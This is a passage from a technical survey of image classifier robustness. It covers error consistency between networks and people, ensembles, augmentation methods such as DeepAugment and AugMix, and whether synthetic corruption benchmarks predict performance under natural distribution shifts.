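| Both wrong | 40 | 140 |

The second network is right on 60 of the 200 images that the first gets wrong, or 30%. If their errors were independent, it would be right on 80%.

A kappa of 0 means that two networks agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they tend to fail on different images. Kappa can reach 1 only if their accuracies are equal. In one experiment with silhouettes, people averaged 75% and convolutional networks 54%. Even if people had been right on every image that the networks got right, the two would have agreed on at most 79% of images, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.56. A low kappa between a strong classifier and a weak one may therefore reflect their difference in accuracy.

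Kappa is noisy on small test sets. With 160 images, two equally accurate classifiers that make independent errors will have a kappa between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of cases. Geirhos and colleagues simulated the range expected by chance for their data because Cohen's original formula for the margin of error was wrong.

Kappa also doesn't account for which wrong label each network gives. If one network labels a dragonfly as a banana and the other labels it as a skunk, kappa counts this as agreement.

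### Networks against networks, and against people

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, and to people who had classified the same images into 16 everyday categories. The images included silhouettes, edge drawings and the cue-conflict pictures from the dispute over texture bias. On all three kinds, errors were more consistent between networks than between people. The highest value, 0.793 on the edge drawings, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and in how their layers are connected.

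On the 1,280 cue-conflict images, the team also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers had modelled on the visual system of primates:

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |

CORnet-S led a benchmark of similarity to the primate brain, yet its errors matched those of a plain ResNet-50 and hardly matched people's. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not make more human-like errors on these images or on the edge drawings, though they did on silhouettes. Differences in accuracy may explain part of the low agreement between networks and people. They probably don't explain it on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where both scored around 96% and still made different errors, but only two people took that test.

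Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 shifted datasets, with 85,120 answers from 90 people. Most of the shifts were synthetic, such as noise, rotation and false colours. On sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, nearly all the models formed one cluster with highly consistent errors, and people formed a separate cluster. The models' cluster included convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, and *self-supervised* networks, which learn from images without using their labels.

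A few models trained on far more data fell between the two. These included SWSL, a pair of convolutional networks trained on 940 million images, and CLIP. For the first time, some models' errors on sketches were more consistent with people's errors than with those of standard networks.

On 12 of the 17 datasets, where the models were often more accurate than people, the more robust models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its consistency with people. People were more accurate than the models on these five, so improving a model's accuracy brought it closer to theirs and raised the highest kappa it could reach. This may explain some of the apparent convergence.

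### How shared mistakes could produce the linear trend

Similar errors could also explain the linear trend. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) starts from a 2019 finding by Mania and others that ImageNet models agree about 25 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. Two models with 76% accuracy would therefore agree on about 88.5% of images instead of 63.5%, which gives a kappa of nearly 0.7.

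Mania and Sra worked with a related quantity, the *dominance probability* $d$. It is the share of images that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1 \le p_2$, then

$$c_{\text{obs}} = 1 - (p_2 - p_1) - 2d$$

The two models with 80% accuracy in the earlier example have a $d$ of 6%, so their agreement is 88%. Among 66 ImageNet models, $d$ was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. The better model in a pair correctly classified most of the images that the worse one did, along with others that the worse one got wrong.

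Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that the weaker ones do. All three then get the same 60% of images right, the second model adds 10%, and the third adds another 10%. On a shifted test set, the sizes of these three groups change. If the two added groups shrink or grow by similar proportions, the middle model stays about halfway between the others and all three lie near a line. If the first added group grows to 40% while the second vanishes, the scores might be 50%, 90% and 90%, which are far from a line. Nested successes therefore keep the models near a line only if the shift is also moderate.

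Mania and Sra measured the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 and found that most groups of this kind grew or shrank by no more than about a third. Under a shift that large, the middle of the three nested models can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. If the three models had the same accuracies but independent errors, the middle one could be 16.3 points from the line.

The argument explains the trend only roughly, because real models on ImageNetV2 lie much closer to the line than 5.5 points. The Gaussian theory of Miller and colleagues is another possible explanation for a linear trend, and it applies to each classifier separately, without requiring any agreement between them. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence that two particular models fail on the same images, and a tester still has to compare them directly.

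The theory implies that if a model rises well above the line after a moderate shift, it probably gets some images right that more accurate models miss. Consistent with this, Andreassen and colleagues reported in 2021 that image-text models trained on web data have higher dominance probabilities than earlier models.

### Which differences in training change the mistakes

Most of the models in these early comparisons had learned from ImageNet's labels in much the same way, so their similarity might come from a narrow choice of models. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tested this with 82 models. They compared each with a ResNet-50 and sorted them by how its training differed:

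| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Models |
|---|---|
| Only the random starting weights | not stated |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 51 |
| Architecture | 17 |
| Training objective, on the same images | 2 |
| Training dataset, often with a new objective too | 12 |

The main comparison used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. The measure was the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets right, which is $1 - c_{\text{obs}}$. This share rose in the order of the table, from a restart to a new dataset. Changing the architecture therefore made the models' errors differ more than changing the settings did, but less than changing the data.

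They then combined the models in pairs to form *ensembles*, which merge the outputs of several models into one answer. When only one model in a pair is right, the ensemble usually gives the more confident model's answer. The ResNet-50 scored 76.5% alone, and ALIGN, an image-text model trained on web data, scored 75.5% in zero-shot classification. Their ensemble scored 83.4%.

The gain came partly from specialisation. CLIP did better on human-made things, and the ResNet-50 on animals and other natural classes. Each also tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right. Models with different architectures specialised too, but not in particular groups of classes.

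Adding even a much weaker model could improve accuracy. A zero-shot CLIP model with 63.3% accuracy raised a ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 77.7%. In another experiment, the team started with BiT, a network pretrained on 300 million images that had 82.9% accuracy, and repeatedly added whichever weaker model helped most. The ensemble reached 86.7%, although none of the added models exceeded 77.4% alone. This figure may be somewhat optimistic because the team picked the best additions by their measured accuracy.

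The order of the categories is somewhat uncertain because only two models represent a new objective on the same data. The models with the most distinctive errors tended to differ in both data and objective, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured errors and ensembles on ordinary ImageNet images, and two models that make different errors on photographs might still both fail on sketches.

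### Why networks share mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues (2021) compare how training data and architecture affect the classification of shifted images. Each row of the table pairs a standard ResNet-50 with another network. BagNet-9 is a modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels.

| Second network | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
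| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

On every dataset, errors stayed more alike when only the architecture changed, to VGG-16, than when only the training data changed. This suggests that training data is the main cause of shared errors. But a network trained on stylised images is probably much better at classifying them than an ordinary ResNet-50 is, and unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can be. A network at 80% accuracy and one at 40% cannot exceed a kappa of 0.29, however similar their weaknesses. Comparing pairs with matched accuracy would give a clearer answer.

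Later training may also undo the effect of new data. Hendrycks's team pretrained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, because earlier research suggested that scene classifiers learn different internal features and so might make different errors. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, the network scored 1.56% on ImageNet-A, slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. The fine-tuning may have made its errors similar again to those of other ImageNet networks.

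The evidence on the training objective is mixed. On sketches, self-supervised networks fell in the same cluster as supervised ones. One self-supervised method, SimCLR, was unusually accurate on noise and low contrast, but supervised networks trained with the same random alterations to their images did just as well, so the advantage came from the alterations rather than the objective. On ordinary photographs, results from Gontijo-Lopes's team suggest that a different objective does diversify errors, but the team's evidence comes from only two models.

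Shared shortcuts would explain why data matters more than architecture. If snow predicts "shovel" in the training set, any sufficiently flexible network can learn that cue. Geirhos's team proposed this explanation, while acknowledging that it could be wrong, and predicted that a flexible vision transformer would share more errors with a ResNet-50 than the heavily restricted BagNet-9 would. It did on all five datasets, although the difference on cue-conflict images was only 0.04. BagNet-9 may also be less accurate than the transformer, which would lower its kappa regardless of which shortcuts it used. A direct test would remove the suspected cue, for example by replacing the snow, and check whether both networks' predictions change.

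Some images are hard for people and networks alike, and this alone raises kappa. Suppose two networks each get 95% of the easy images right and 65% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and their errors are otherwise independent. Both score 80% overall, and kappa is 0.14. Networks can therefore share errors because an object is too small to make out, even if they have no flaw in common. Comparing their errors with people's helps to separate shared flaws from general difficulty. On sketches, people's errors follow a different pattern from the networks', so general difficulty cannot fully explain the errors the networks share.

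Wrong labels have a similar effect, and a larger one as models improve. Geirhos's team cites an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet labels are plainly wrong. Suppose the same is true of a test set, that both networks count as wrong on all of those images, and that their other errors are independent:

| Accuracy of both networks | Kappa from wrong labels alone |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.57 |

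This is an extreme case, because networks sometimes reproduce a wrong label. Still, a tester who finds a kappa of 0.6 between two excellent classifiers should inspect the images both got wrong before attributing the agreement to the classifiers. Wrong labels in the training set appear to matter less. Geirhos's team relabelled all of ImageNet's training images with CLIP and trained a new ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more robust than an ordinary one. The experiment was designed to find out why CLIP does well, so it is only indirect evidence about shared errors.

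The evidence therefore best supports training data as a cause of shared failures on shifted images, and shortcuts in that data are a plausible mechanism. Difficult images and faulty labels contribute more on some test sets than on others.

### Ensembles and second opinions

Shared errors limit what an ensemble can gain. In the example of two networks with 80% accuracy, a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would reach 96% if their errors were independent, but only 86% with a kappa of 0.625. A real ensemble has no such rule and usually does worse. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann warned in 2020 that, because of shared errors, ensembles of convolutional networks might be less effective than people hoped.

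The same problem affects a system that accepts an answer only when two networks agree and sends the remaining images to a person. The table assumes the system checks 1,000 images with the same two networks.

| | Accepted answers | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, always the same wrong label | 680 | 5.9% |
| Kappa of 0.625, always the same wrong label | 880 | 15.9% |
| Kappa of 0.625, the same wrong label half the time | 810 | 8.6% |

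With one network and no check, 20% of the answers would be wrong. In the second row, the check removes little of that risk, and agreement could give the operator false confidence. A tester should record the labels as well as the errors because, as in the third row, two networks that fail on the same dragonfly still trigger the alarm if one answers "banana" and the other "skunk".

A developer who wants a second model that makes different mistakes should therefore look first for one with different training data, and preferably a different training objective. A different architecture helps less. The best partner is not necessarily the most accurate model. Gontijo-Lopes's team found that, among weaker models, the best partner for the full ALIGN model (84.7% accuracy) was an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet (77.9%), and the pair reached 85.8%. Two image-text models from different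 companies may make a poor pair if they were trained on much the same web pages.

The developer also has to measure the pair on the kind of images the system will receive. The standard ResNet-50 and its stylised counterpart had a kappa of 0.10 on edge drawings but 0.67 on silhouettes, so a low value on one shift does not guarantee a low value on another. Both networks should receive the same images and choose from the same classes. Including a second copy of the first network, trained from a different random start, helps because its kappa with the first shows how much agreement to expect when only the random start differs.

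A tester can also look for likely failures with a single model, by running it on altered copies of each image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, applied artificial corruptions to images that a model had classified correctly, and ranked the images by the average probability that the model still gave the correct class. They then used photographs of the same images on a screen or in print to see which ones the model got wrong. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the 20% of images ranked riskiest included 67% of the failures on mildly degraded screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. Ranking by the model's confidence on the original image captured 58% and 36%. The method needs the correct label for each image, so it can help a tester decide which images to photograph again, but it cannot check a classifier's answers in use.

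## Changing the training method or the architecture

A developer who cannot collect more pictures can alter the existing training pictures, change the training objective or build a different network. A new architecture changes a network's mistakes less than new training data does, so large gains from these methods would be surprising. They are worth trying early, though, because they require computing time rather than new labels.

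### Altering the training images

*Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of the pictures with their original labels. The simplest kind adds noise. Speckle noise, for example, multiplies each pixel value by $1 + u$, where $u$ is a random number from a bell curve. Style transfer, the method behind Stylized-ImageNet, repaints each photograph in the style of an artwork.

AugMix starts from simple operations such as shifting the picture sideways or reducing the number of brightness levels. It applies several random chains of these operations, $c_1, \dots, c_k$, to the same picture $x$, and blends the results with the original:

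$$x_{\text{aug}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

The weights $w_i$ are random and add up to one, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending produces a large variety of pictures while keeping most of them recognisable.

Other methods combine two training pictures. Mixup averages their pixels and their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 70% dog and 30% teapot has the label "70% dog, 30% teapot". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another.

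Adversarial training chooses the alteration by attacking the network. For each training picture, the algorithm searches for the small pixel change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the changed picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training is much slower than ordinary training because searching for $\delta$ takes several extra passes through the network per picture. It is designed to defend against attacks, and only experiments can show whether it also helps with drawings or blur.

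### DeepAugment, step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted distortions more varied than those that simple operations on pixels can produce. Their method, DeepAugment, uses an *image-to-image network*, which takes a picture and returns another picture. They used two existing ones. CAE compresses a picture and reconstructs it, and EDSR enlarges a picture while filling in detail. Left alone, either network returns something close to its input. DeepAugment damages the network first, so that the output is distorted:

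1. Load the image-to-image network with its trained weights.
2. Pick a random set of distortions and apply them to the weights, for example by setting some to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them.
3. Pass a training picture through the damaged network. At random layers, distort the signal as well, for example by negating part of it or applying an extra activation function.
4. Save the output under the original picture's label.
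5. Move on to the next picture. With a probability of 5%, draw a new set of weight distortions first, so each set lasts for about 20 pictures on average.
6. Repeat with the other network, then train the classifier on the original pictures and both distorted copies together.

The team did not tune the distortions, and the choice of image-to-image network made little difference. On ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 60.3% when trained with the EDSR copies alone, 58.5% with the CAE copies alone, and 57.8% with both.

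Noise2Net is a version of DeepAugment in which the image-to-image network has random, untrained weights. Each of its four blocks adds a random transformation of the picture to the picture itself, $x + \varepsilon f(x)$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.375 and 0.75. New weights for every batch of pictures keep the distortions varied. The error rate was 57.6%, practically the same as with the trained networks, so DeepAugment's benefit evidently does not depend on what CAE and EDSR had learned about images. Combining Noise2Net with CAE and EDSR lowered the error to 56.0%, which suggests that the benefit comes from the variety of distortions.

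### Larger networks and attention modules

The simplest change to the architecture is to make the network bigger. A ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, compared with 25.5 million for a ResNet-50.

Attention modules are small additions to a convolutional network. Squeeze-and-Excitation (SE) averages each feature over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen some features and weaken others. CBAM does the same, and also strengthens or weakens regions of the image. Hendrycks's team calls both "self-attention" because they let distant parts of an image influence each other, but a vision transformer uses self-attention in place of convolutions.

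### The effects side by side

The next table shows the error rates of a ResNet-152 and of a ResNet-50 with various remedies, all trained on ImageNet-1K alone. *Real Blurry Images* is the set of 1,000 naturally blurry Flickr pictures. *ImageNet-C* applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet test images at five strengths.

ImageNet-C has its own score, because some corruptions are much harder than others. For corruption $c$, the tester adds up the network's error rates $E_{c,s}$ over the five strengths $s$ and divides by AlexNet's total:

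$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a classifier's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions. A classifier that scores 50 makes about half as many errors as AlexNet, and one that scores above 100 makes more.

| Network | ImageNet error | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-A error | Real Blurry Images error | ImageNet-C mCE |
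|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 63.9% | 97.8% | 58.7% | 76.7 |
| + speckle noise | 24.2% | 62.1% | – | 56.9% | 68.3 |
| + adversarial training | 46.2% | 68.6% | 98.3% | 71.6% | 94.0 |
| + style transfer | 25.4% | 58.5% | 98.0% | 56.7% | 69.3 |
| + AugMix | 22.5% | 58.9% | 96.2% | 54.4% | 65.3 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3% | 57.8% | 96.5% | 54.2% | 60.4 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.2% | 96.1% | 51.7% | 53.6 |
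| + CBAM attention | 22.4% | 63.2% | 93.1% | 56.5% | 70.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 58.7% | 93.9% | 54.3% | 69.3 |

DeepAugment with AugMix worked best on renditions, real blur and artificial corruptions. It lowered the ImageNet-R error by 10.7 points, twice as much as a ResNet-152 did, but slightly raised the error on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-A, it raised accuracy only from 2.2% to 3.9%, while the ResNet-152 reached 6.1%.

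The comparison between AugMix and CBAM shows most clearly that the more robust network on one test can be the less robust on another. The two networks are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. AugMix's error on renditions is 4.3 percentage points lower than CBAM's, but CBAM labels almost twice as many of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly (6.9% against 3.8%).

Attention modules can increase error on renditions. Adding SE modules to a ResNet-152 lowered its error on ordinary photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes from 6.8% to 6.6%, but raised its error on the renditions from 58.7% to 60.0%. The same happened with a ResNet-101 and a ResNeXt-101.

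On ImageNet-A, augmentations that combine images did better than the others. In earlier work on the dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues reported 6.6% accuracy for a ResNet-50 with Mixup and 7.3% with CutMix. Replacing the ResNet's blocks with Res2Net blocks raised accuracy to 14.6%, though any network slightly better than a ResNet-50 scores much higher on this test set.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did badly on every test in the table. On artificial fog its corruption error was 118, so it made more mistakes than AlexNet. Its accuracy gap between photographs and renditions shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because its error on the photographs of those classes tripled to 25.1%.

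### Shopfronts and clothes

The same augmentations did little for the storefront and clothing pictures, where the tests change the country or how people photograph a garment. Hendrycks's team reports error rates for the storefronts and mean average precision (mAP), where higher is better, for the clothing.

| Network | North American shopfronts, error | French shopfronts, error | Clothes, ID mAP | Clothes, shifted mAP |
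|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.2% | 56.7% | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| + style transfer | 29.9% | 59.3% | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| + DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% | 79.7 | 56.3 |
| + AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% | 80.4 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152 | – | – | 80.0 | 57.1 |

AugMix lowered the error on French images by 1.3 points, which is about the size of the sampling error, and left a gap of 28.8 points between the United States and France. Style transfer and DeepAugment, two of the best methods for renditions, made the classifier worse in both countries, possibly because they blur or repaint the lettering on shop signs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that existing augmentations either work mainly against texture bias or are not varied enough to imitate a change in building styles.

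On the clothing images, nearly every method that raised the score on shifted images also raised it on ordinary ones. The one exception, an SE module, raised the shifted score by 0.2 points and lowered the ordinary score by the same amount. Across the nine networks tested, the two scores had a correlation of 0.94 and the gap between them stayed between 22.1 and 23.4 points, so the gains were in general accuracy.

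Designing an augmentation for the expected shift did not work especially well either. The team tried random erasing, which deletes rectangles from the training pictures to imitate hidden garments. On heavily hidden garments, it raised mAP from 41.2 to 42.6, while style transfer, which does not imitate hidden garments, raised it to 43.2.

### Do artificial corruptions predict natural failures?

Developers often choose a remedy by its score on ImageNet-C, because corrupted images are easy to generate. This makes sense only if robustness to the corruptions carries over to natural shifts, and the two main groups disagreed about whether it does.

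Taori and colleagues compared their non-standard models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the repeat of ImageNet's test set, with the same models' robustness to two kinds of synthetic change. The linear correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

For example, one of their models, a ResNet-50 trained on four corruptions (noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression), had an average accuracy of 51.8% on corrupted pictures. Another, a plain ResNet-34 with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (about 73%), averaged 40.5%. Yet both had almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.05 and 0.12 points).

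Robustness to some individual corruptions was a better predictor than average robustness across corruptions. Robustness to one version of the brightness test had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2 and 0.48 with robustness on ObjectNet. But models trained on brightness changes did not gain effective robustness on either dataset, so a developer could not use the correlation to improve a network.

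Hendrycks and colleagues answered with ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images, two natural shifts on which augmentations designed with computer-altered pictures reduced the error. The blur results come closest to a direct test, because ImageNet-C includes four kinds of artificial blur. Ranking the team's ten networks by their error on artificial blur gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their error on real blur (rank correlation 0.94). Ranking them by ordinary ImageNet error gives a correlation of only 0.47 with the real-blur ranking.

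Real Blurry Images has 1,000 pictures, so a difference of less than about four points between two networks could be chance, though the margin is probably smaller because all the networks classified the same pictures. The 7-point improvement from DeepAugment with AugMix is too large to be chance, but the 2-point gains from speckle noise and style transfer may not be. Real blur is also the natural shift that most resembles a synthetic one, so improvement on it is weak evidence of improvement on other cameras, years or countries.

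Taori's group then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to its tests, with the results in an appendix. The group conceded the main point, reporting that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 points on a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 figure is close to Hendrycks's result, a 10.7-point reduction in error with almost no change in ordinary accuracy.

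The same appendix reports limits to this claim. The DeepAugment models had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Across all the non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35. It was 0.76 in a narrower group that excluded adversarially trained models and models with extra training data. A network trained on web pictures may do well on drawings because it trained on drawings, whatever its score on artificial noise, and such models would weaken the overall correlation. A developer choosing between augmentations for a fixed training set is comparing models like those in the narrower group, so ImageNet-C is a fairly good guide to their robustness on renditions.

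Adversarial training also did better in this appendix than in Hendrycks's table. One adversarially trained model, with added blocks that filter noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it labelled more renditions correctly than the same network without the treatment. The highest accuracy without extra data, 57.8%, came from a network trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial pictures alongside clean ones and normalises the two kinds separately. That network was an EfficientNet with higher ordinary accuracy than the ResNeXt in Hendrycks's tests, so its lead is not due to AdvProp alone. Still, the poor result of one adversarially trained ResNet-50 is not enough to judge the whole method.

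### How much of the dispute remains

The two groups agree on nearly all the measurements. Both find that varied augmentation helps on renditions, and neither finds that it helps on every natural shift. Hendrycks's storefront and clothing results support Taori's doubts. Both recommend testing on several datasets.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong for evidence from two shifts that both change the local texture or sharpness of the image. Taori and colleagues drew a different conclusion, that existing remedies helped little or not at all on natural shifts. This was fair for the seven shifts in their main study, but none of those used renditions.

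The correlation of 0.24 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the models' effective robustness values on ImageNetV2 lie within a point or two of zero, and each has a margin of error of almost a point. Even a good predictor has a low correlation with a quantity that hardly varies. The result does show that none of these remedies achieved much on ImageNetV2, but we can infer less from it about whether corruption tests could identify a remedy that did.

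The range of corruptions may matter too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Laugros and colleagues that synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness much better when the tests cover a broad range of alterations. Taori's average already covered many corruptions, so "a broad range" must mean different kinds of alteration, not just more corruptions.

ImageNet-C is a reasonable first test for a classifier that will have to handle noise, blur or unfamiliar textures, but it cannot replace testing on pictures from other countries if the classifier will be used there.

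### The comparison with a thousand times more data

The abstract of Hendrycks's paper claims that the new augmentation "outperforms models pretrained with 1000× more labeled data". The comparison is with a ResNeXt-101 that had trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. Whether the claim is true depends on the test set:

| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet error | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-A error |
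|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.7% | 66.7 | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1% | 44.5 | 47.9% | 88.5% |
| Pretraining on Instagram | 17.8% | 51.7 | 24.2% | 54.6% |

The claim holds on ImageNet-C, where the augmented network did better on all of the 15 corruptions except fog and brightness. On ImageNet-R it made about twice as many errors as the Instagram network, whose training data probably included many renditions. On ImageNet-A the augmentations hardly helped. Even on ImageNet-C, the claim holds only for the large network, since a ResNet-50 with the same augmentations had an mCE of 53.6.

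### Testing architectures with the data held fixed

Comparisons between architectures are hard to interpret because a new architecture usually comes with a new training recipe. DeiT-small, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, scored 19.0% on ImageNet-A, while a Res2Net-50 of similar size scored 14.6%. But DeiT's recipe includes Mixup, which had raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 4 points, so the recipe could explain the whole difference.

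In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) avoided differences in data and training by training 49 architectures on ImageNet-1K with the same settings. They concluded that at similar sizes convolutional networks were more robust to "natural noise" and transformers to adversarial attacks. However, their natural noise includes ImageNet-C, whose corruptions are synthetic. On ImageNet-A, the only test that used natural photographs of classes the models had been trained on, the transformer Swin-B came first and the convolutional network ResNeXt-101 second. Swin-B was only fifth on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so general accuracy cannot explain its lead.

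*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million weights, each adapted to six small datasets by adversarial training. With two loss functions and three ways of adapting the weights, this makes 1,440 combinations. The more successful loss, TRADES, keeps accuracy on clean pictures as a separate goal:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

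The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture $x$. The second penalises the network when its predicted probabilities for the attacked picture $x'$ differ from those for $x$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best, despite the popularity of transformers. These results are a practical guide to resisting corruptions and attacks, but they don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the 40 networks had different pretraining data, and they don't measure robustness to natural shifts, because all the tests were synthetic.

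In a narrower experiment that kept the data fixed, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026, *Benefit of Structured Representations*) modified ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so that turning a picture by 90 degrees rearranges the network's internal features in a known way. The network therefore does not have to learn from examples that a sideways cat is still a cat. They trained the original and modified networks from scratch on nine datasets. The modified network had a sixth as many weights and was 10.26 points more accurate on average.

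They also tested the two versions on three shifted datasets and took the modified network's lead there as evidence against mere memorisation. Setting those leads beside the leads on ordinary test pictures gives a less exciting result:

| Training set | Shifted test set | Lead on ordinary pictures | Lead on shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | another set of dog pictures | 15.22 points | 15.26 points |
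| PCam (tissue patches) | Camelyon17 | 1.84 points | 2.25 points |
| SUN397 (scenes) | Places365 | 2.74 points | 1.49 points |

The modified network improves on shifted pictures by roughly as much as it improves in general, so there is no clear sign of effective robustness. Its lead on ordinary pictures also depends on having little training data. The lead shrank by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in the training set, and at that rate it would disappear at about 267,000 pictures. After both networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the ordinary ConvNeXt was ahead by 2.84 points on average.

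Hölzl and colleagues also tried to teach the ordinary ConvNeXt the same symmetry by randomly rotating its training images, but its accuracy fell by 7.71 points on average. So augmentation can make the task harder to learn even when it leaves every label correct.

### Training for long enough

The length of training can distort any of these comparisons. Ponnock trained small vision transformers, the students, to copy a teacher's attention maps, and compared them with networks that started from the teacher's weights. Both groups trained on the same images of 100 ImageNet classes. The students copied the attention maps almost perfectly, but they kept a smaller share of their accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2 than the other networks did.

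Ponnock found that this apparent weakness of the method came largely from the stopping rule. Training ended once ordinary accuracy had stopped improving for 25 epochs (passes through the data), so the three copying runs ended after 145 to 290 of the planned 300. When he reran them to the end, the difference in the share of accuracy kept fell below one percentage point in two of the three runs, because accuracy on shifted pictures had kept improving after ordinary accuracy levelled off. He also forced the students' attention to spread over more varied parts of the image, which changed the attention maps considerably but had no detectable effect on robustness.

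These networks are small, and the tests cover only 15 of the 100 classes on ImageNet-A and 19 on ImageNet-R, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger networks. The precaution is still easy to take. For example, DeepAugment trains on three versions of every picture and ordinary training uses one, so a developer comparing them should give both networks the same number of weight updates and let both finish their schedules before running the shifted tests.

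## Training on larger and more varied data

The best augmentation for renditions recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that a ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet-R, and it hardly helped on ImageNet-A. Some networks trained on very large image collections have done far better on both tests, but others have gained almost nothing, so the size of a collection is a poor guide to how much training on it will help.

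### More pictures, with mixed results

Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet-1K, ranging from 1/2 to 1/32 of the images. Smaller subsets gave lower accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but effective robustness did not change. It also stayed the same when they trained networks on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested them on those 125.

A random subset contains the same kinds of pictures as the whole, so these experiments mainly vary the number of pictures. They also cover only training sets smaller than ImageNet-1K. But the ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 either, and Taori's team suggested that the diversity or quality of its labels might explain this.

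Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K gave a ResNet-50 very different gains on different tests:

| Test | ImageNet-1K only | ImageNet-21K first |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the 200 ImageNet-R classes, error | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet-R, error | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 2.2% | 11.4% |
| Clothes, ID mAP | 77.6 | 80.8 |
| Clothes, shifted mAP | 55.1 | 58.3 |

Hendrycks and colleagues found that error fell about as much on renditions as on photographs, so the gap between the two hardly changed. On images of clothes, both scores rose by 3.2, which looks like a gain in general accuracy.

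The fivefold rise on ImageNet-A is the exception, but small general improvements have large effects on that test set. A ResNet-50 with CBAM attention modules also has an error of 7.0% on the photographs in the first row and scores 6.9% on ImageNet-A. About half of the 9.2-point gain from ImageNet-21K could therefore come from better ordinary accuracy, and the rest is probably due to the extra pictures.

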